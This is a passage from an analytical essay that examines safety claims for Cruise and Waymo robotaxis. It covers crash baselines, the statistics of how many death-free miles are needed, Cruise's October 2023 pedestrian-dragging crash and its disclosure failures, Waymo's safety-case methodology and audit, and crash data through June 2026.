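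Koopman was glad that Cruise had released its method, including how it estimated injury risk, and that the baseline was specific to San Francisco instead of a national average. But he noted that the drivers in the baseline mostly used leased cars, and that almost a third were under 30. He summed up the result as Cruise being better than "a young male ride hail driver in a leased vehicle". That overstates how young the drivers were, but he was right that a comparison with ride-hail drivers does not show that Cruise was safer than an average driver. He accepted that the comparison was fair if Cruise meant to replace Uber and Lyft drivers.

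Koopman also saw no adjustment for weather, time of day or congestion. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) lists time of day among the factors that should match. In early 2022 Cruise tested its driverless cars only at night, when there is less traffic but more drunk driving, so it is hard to tell whether the mismatch favoured Cruise or the human drivers.

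With the new baseline, Cruise raised its claims to 65% fewer collisions, 94% fewer as primary contributor and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, as reported in the press release *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (PR Newswire). These percentages imply about 23 collisions in the first million miles, including about two in the second category and three in the third. That total is 54% below what the old baseline of one collision per 20,000 miles would predict, so the improvement seems to have come from the new baseline and not from better driving.

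A gap of 23 against 65 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the claim depends on whether Cruise counted both sides in the same way. There are several reasons for doubt:

- Cruise had listed 36 collisions, not 23. It left out those it thought a human driver would not have reported, because its sensors register even a light tap. If all 36 count, the reduction falls from 65% to about 45%.
- Cruise judged its own cars' contribution crash by crash, but for the human drivers it assumed primary contribution in half of all crashes. A subset of the human data supported that assumption, with a share slightly over 50%.
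- The baseline treated any crash with a pedestrian or cyclist as severe enough to carry a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise's list had five contacts with such road users, yet its percentage leaves room for only about three severe crashes of any kind. All five people had touched a stationary car and none reported an injury, so Cruise may have had good reason to exclude some of them.

In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) suspected that the human crash rate was too high. The researchers who calculated it had combined two datasets and might have counted some crashes twice. They had also found a lower rate in one small area where they had high confidence in the data, but used a higher one for the whole city. Chen and Shladover compared Cruise's driverless cars with Uber's 2020 trips in San Francisco and found that Cruise's cars crashed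 more often per mile, but they considered the samples too small to draw a conclusion. Their comparison may also be unfair to Cruise, because AV companies must report even minor crashes, while many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, also analyzed crash reports in 2023. Koopman cited her finding that, away from interstate highways, Cruise had about eight times as many non-fatal crashes per mile as average US drivers, and Waymo about four times as many. Both companies' rates were similar to those of Uber and Lyft in California. Depending on the baseline and the method, Cruise was much worse than human drivers, about the same, or 65% better. Flannagan defended the Michigan study as a way to overcome the limits of existing data, and it does count minor crashes that police reports miss. Koopman concluded that the study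 could support a claim that Cruise was on track to be safe by its own criteria, but not a claim that Cruise had proved it was safe.

### Deaths and the miles needed to measure them

Cruise cited a RAND projection that AVs 10% safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 US deaths over 35 years, and said it appeared "on track to far exceed" that benefit, though it did not say outright that its cars reduced deaths. Koopman objected that Cruise's data and the baseline study each covered only about five million miles, while human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

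At a rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.05 deaths in five million miles, and would have about a 95% chance of causing none. Even a fleet five times as deadly would have a 78% chance of causing none. The public could therefore learn almost nothing about Cruise's fatality rate from its lack of deaths.

If deaths occur independently at a steady rate of one per 100 million miles, the chance of none in *m* million miles is e^(−m/100). To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than this, the company needs enough death-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

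e^(−m/100) = 0.05, so m = 100 × ln 20 ≈ 300.

The required distance is therefore 300 million miles without a death, or 60 times what Cruise had driven. One death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. At Koopman and Widen's rate of one death per 74 million miles, the required distance without a death would be about 222 million miles.

Koopman was not always so careful about the number of miles needed. In his July testimony, he said that companies with up to three million miles needed at least 97 million more without a death before they might confirm that computers are safer than human drivers. But 100 million miles without a death give only 63% confidence that computers are at least as safe. On his blog the next day, he gave a better range of 300 million to 1 billion miles.

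Cruise acknowledged that its record was in "the early stages of gaining the statistical power" that comes with many more miles, but still called its results "compelling evidence" that AVs were already making roads safer. That claim was defensible for collisions if the baseline was sound, but Cruise had no comparable evidence about deaths.

### The October 2023 crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging.

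Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. By the time Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, more than 100 employees, including Vogt, knew about the dragging. Staff tried to play the full video at several meetings, but connection problems interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. However, it sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the meetings and discussed the dragging with city officials who saw it. The lawyers found no deliberate plan to hide the video, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

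The inquiry did not cover safety engineering, so Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, searched its technical appendix for engineering lessons. When Cruise published the findings, it said that its car had "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Koopman pointed to data showing that the car could have avoided her entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. He also objected that the car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for remote staff to assess the scene. He warned that Cruise had an interest in the inquiry's outcome, which makes the inquiry's criticisms of the company more credible than its excuses.

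The findings support much of what Koopman had said about disclosure and safety culture. For example, Cruise had a written plan for responding to incidents, but staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Koopman had warned Vogt about this disregard for procedure in 2022, and the abandoned plan is much stronger evidence of it than a car without headlights.

The investigators did not examine Cruise's earlier crash statistics, which covered miles driven before March 2023, so their findings do not show that those statistics were wrong. But the statistics relied on Cruise's own judgment of which collisions to include and who had mainly caused them, and after October the public had less reason to trust that judgment. The crash also illustrates a problem with counting by fault. Because police found the human driver "most at fault", Cruise might have been able to leave its best-known crash out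 of its "primary contributor" figure.

Vogt resigned and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), GM closed Cruise in December 2024, long before Cruise could have driven enough miles to measure its fatality rate.

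## Waymo's safety framework, safety case and crash data

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has driven far enough without human drivers to measure some things that Cruise could not. It has also published three papers on how it decides whether a new version of its system is ready for the road.

### Three papers on method

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company checks its hardware, its software's driving and its fleet operations. Engineers look for hazards, test the software in simulated and staged situations, and replay recorded drives to estimate how often the cars would have crashed. By then Waymo had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver.

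They write that ISO 26262 gave Waymo "significant insights" for analysing hazards, but that Waymo "does not rely strictly or exclusively" on the standard's principles. They consider the standard an imperfect fit for a driverless car, which meets a huge range of conditions and can fail because of how its parts interact, even when each part works. They call Waymo's analyses "consistent with, but not dependent on" the principles of ISO 21448, because the edition then available was designed for driver assistance.

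Waymo therefore claimed conformance to neither standard. Koopman criticised this kind of wording in 2021, although Waymo gave reasons that an outsider can examine. One of those reasons no longer applies, because the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers autonomous vehicles.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo writes its safety case, and describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". It centres on a "case credibility assessment". Waymo's staff work down from the conclusion, asking whether each pass mark is reasonable and whether all the pass marks together justify calling the service safe. They also work up from the evidence, asking whether each test is rigorous and covers enough situations, and they keep checking that the company does what the safety case describes.

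Waymo's template has a column for each argument's limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the safety case team must explain why it rejected the alternatives. This is a sensible guard against collecting only favourable evidence. But Waymo has published the template without the arguments and evidence that fill it, and its authors concede that "well-made arguments do not imply a good" driving system.

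*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the 12 criteria that Waymo reviews before a software release. For one, Waymo predicts the new software's collisions per million miles and compares the rate with a human benchmark. Others cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, and cars that get stranded or hold up traffic. A Safety Board approves the targets and the release, and can limit how many miles the fleet drives with the new software.

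The authors leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Readers therefore know what Waymo compares with human driving, but not how much better its cars have to be. The 2023 paper does give one pass mark, which requires the software to do at least as well in collision-avoidance tests as a model of an ideal, attentive driver.

### The ideal driver

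Waymo published a study using that model in September 2022. The company recreated real crashes in simulation, and its software did better than a driver who is never impaired and never looks away from the danger. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

Koopman (2022), in *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety*, liked the benchmark because no human drives that well and because using it avoids arguments about whether to compare a company's cars with tired teenagers or professional chauffeurs. But he called the result "only half the story", since a safe driver must also avoid mistakes that most people would never make. His example was a video of a Waymo car confused by traffic cones in a construction zone. The car did not crash, but a collection of human crashes is unlikely to include many such scenes.

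Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance. Software that avoids 80 of them but causes 90 new ones would have 110 crashes over the same distance. A test built from the 100 human crashes would show the 80 avoided crashes but not the 90 new ones.

Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, describe the test as similarly limited. They say it covers only conflicts that another road user starts while Waymo's system is working normally. Waymo uses other methods for conflicts that its own cars start. Koopman's criticism is therefore valid if the study is treated as proof of safety, but it doesn't apply to Waymo's framework as a whole. Crash counts from public roads cover both kinds of conflict, because they include crashes caused by the software's own mistakes.

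### One claim in two wordings

In a July 2023 blog post, Waymo's chief safety officer wrote that "it's clear" its cars are "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities" (Waymo, 2023). Four months earlier, Waymo's safety case team had written that high confidence in outcome measures such as collision counts "will only be achieved in a number of years".

Koopman objected to the marketing version that month, in a post on the same page as *My Automated Vehicle Safety Prediction for 2024*. He noted that Waymo's academic-style papers state their claims much more rigorously. He did not say that Waymo's data were wrong, and he thought the company could reasonably have said that its models projected fewer injuries and indicated it was on track to reduce deaths.

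Koopman was right about deaths. The blog post cited a million driverless miles without a reported injury, but that is too few miles to show a lower death rate, since average human drivers would cause only about 0.01 deaths over that distance. The post's direct evidence on fatal crashes came from simulations of past crashes in Chandler, Arizona.

The contradiction remained after the post was published. Waymo says on its crash data page that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities. As of August 2026, Waymo still said on another page that the data indicate its cars are already reducing fatalities.

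### Absence of unreasonable risk

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". Favarò and colleagues say Waymo chose it because automotive standards define safety this way and US law requires it of vehicles on public roads. They add that no activity is free of risk, so the public has to agree on how much is acceptable.

Koopman (2025) objects to defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, though he doesn't single out Waymo. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, he asks his audience whether they would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible, and likens absence of unreasonable risk to "non-toxic". He takes it to mean "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and argues that acceptable safety requires more.

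In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that ISO 26262's definition of harm as injury to people is too narrow for robotaxis. A robotaxi that stops in the road to avoid a crash may injure nobody but still delay a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, though no one definitively linked any of them to an injury.

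They also point out that carmakers tend to judge hazards one at a time. If a car has 1,000 hazards that each cause one serious crash per billion miles, each hazard looks negligible, but together they cause one serious crash per million miles. That is about five times the human rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require a company to add up its risks, but UL 4600 strongly recommends it.

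The recall test can be stricter than the food analogy suggests. NHTSA can seek a recall over a single behaviour, even if the vehicles are safer than human drivers overall. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system that its manufacturer had to recall because it rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

Waymo's version of the goal is also broader than the one they criticise, since its criteria include traffic rules and delays to other vehicles. Waymo predicts an overall collision rate, which combines many crash hazards. However, Favarò and colleagues write that a full numerical total across all sources of harm is "not currently achievable", so Waymo's leaders must use judgment to combine the criteria.

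The remaining disagreement is about who sets the limits. Koopman defines a system as acceptable when its safety case shows that it meets every limit its stakeholders impose. At Waymo, an internal board approves limits that the public does not see, so cities and other road users can't check whether they are strict.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, the inspection company that had audited Aurora's safety management system, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. Waymo said the programme followed all the guidance in the AVSC's best practice for assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on systems and software assurance, but did not mention UL 4600.

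By this account, TÜV SÜD audited the process and did not judge whether the evidence shows that the cars are safe. For example, auditors can confirm that engineers record counter-arguments, as the policy requires, without deciding whether the engineers were right to reject them. The audit still makes it more credible that Waymo follows the method it published in 2023.

Shortly before the audit, Koopman described a more demanding kind of review in *Independence and Safety*. He calls a review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer. Even an honest assessor fails that test if they hold a few million dollars in stock options that a delayed launch would wipe out.

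UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. Assessors must not have taken part in the engineering, and their managers must be sufficiently independent of the design team. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit the assessors' independence.

TÜV SÜD is an outside company with its own management, but Waymo's announcement does not cover the auditors' qualifications, possible conflicts of interest or accreditation. Waymo also has an internal independent reviewer for the safety case. Waymo does not explain in its papers what happens if that person objects, which Koopman considers essential because an assessment has limited value if executives can ignore it. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product, makes the final decision on a release.

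TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, in which staff advise a car when it encounters a confusing situation. Waymo says the car stays in control at all times. Koopman took part in a March 2026 podcast discussion in which this description was disputed on the grounds that remote staff still make safety-critical driving decisions. The crash figures can't show who is responsible, because they measure the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff.

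### Crash data through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
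| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The figures imply that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes the percentage is imprecise, but the reduction is still about 85% after a pessimistic allowance for chance. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, whereas Koopman criticised Cruise for filtering them by fault.

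The benchmark represents all human drivers in those areas, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver there, but not how they compare with an attentive driver, which is the comparison the NIEON model was designed to make.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of Waymo's driving from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers included only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes.

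The IIHS analysis is much better evidence than the less favourable comparison by Missy Cummings that Koopman cited in 2023. IIHS sorted the crash reports itself, although it relied on mileage that Waymo supplied.

The result varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures count different kinds of crash, so both may be right, but Waymo's also depends on a benchmark for human drivers there that is more than three times as high as the one for Phoenix. If the adjustment for location overstates the danger of San Francisco's streets, the 90% is too high.

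Waymo's mileage is now close to the 300 million death-free miles needed to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. But its published results do not separate deaths from serious injuries.

### Old references, new software and empty cars

The March 2026 podcast discussion also included three objections to Waymo's safety claims: some references are outdated or do not support them, the software keeps changing, and the figures can look better because cars sometimes crash while empty.

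The complaint about references applies to parts of Waymo's data page. Waymo answers a question about fault by citing an insurance study that covered 3.8 million miles, less than 2% of Waymo's current total. It also gives two different figures, 60% and 69.7%, for the share of human drivers' property-damage crashes that go unreported, and attributes both to the same NHTSA study.

One such estimate, that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, affects a main result. Waymo raises the human crash rate to correct for this and acknowledges that the true share may vary between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction, and researchers can download the mileage and crash list behind all the results.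 It is fair to criticize the page for weak references, but they don't overturn its conclusion.

The objection about software is harder to answer because Waymo pools the miles from every version. Dividing them would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. But if a new version drove 5 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, too little to notice. Waymo relies on its readiness review to catch a bad release, but the public can't see its targets. The best public reassurance is that the results have stayed similar over time. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes through 2024, and Waymo reports 82% fewer through June 2026, although their methods differ.

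Empty cars lower the injury count. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and in 40 of them the only people hurt are inside the driver's own car. A robotaxi fleet that drives exactly as well, but whose cars are empty for half their miles, would avoid 20 of those 40 because nobody is inside to be hurt. The company could report 20% fewer injury crashes without driving any better.

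Waymo does not publish the share of miles its cars drive empty, so the 50% figure is an assumption. The figure of 40 is probably near the upper limit. When a collision between two cars hurts people in only one of them, the injury is inside one car and outside the other, so own-car injuries can account for at most half of such cases. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists lower the overall share further.

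On these assumptions, a fair human benchmark would be 80 crashes instead of 100. Waymo's equivalent figure is 18, so the reduction would be about 78% instead of 82%. Even if the cars were always empty, the reduction would be 70%.

Waymo makes a similar argument, noting that its injury figures include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. Its airbag data are stronger evidence. Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with a deployed airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%. IIHS does not discuss empty cars in its announcement, and its figure for injury crashes has the same weakness as Waymo's. The institute's 68% figure is less affected because it also includes crashes with enough damage to be reported even if no one was hurt.
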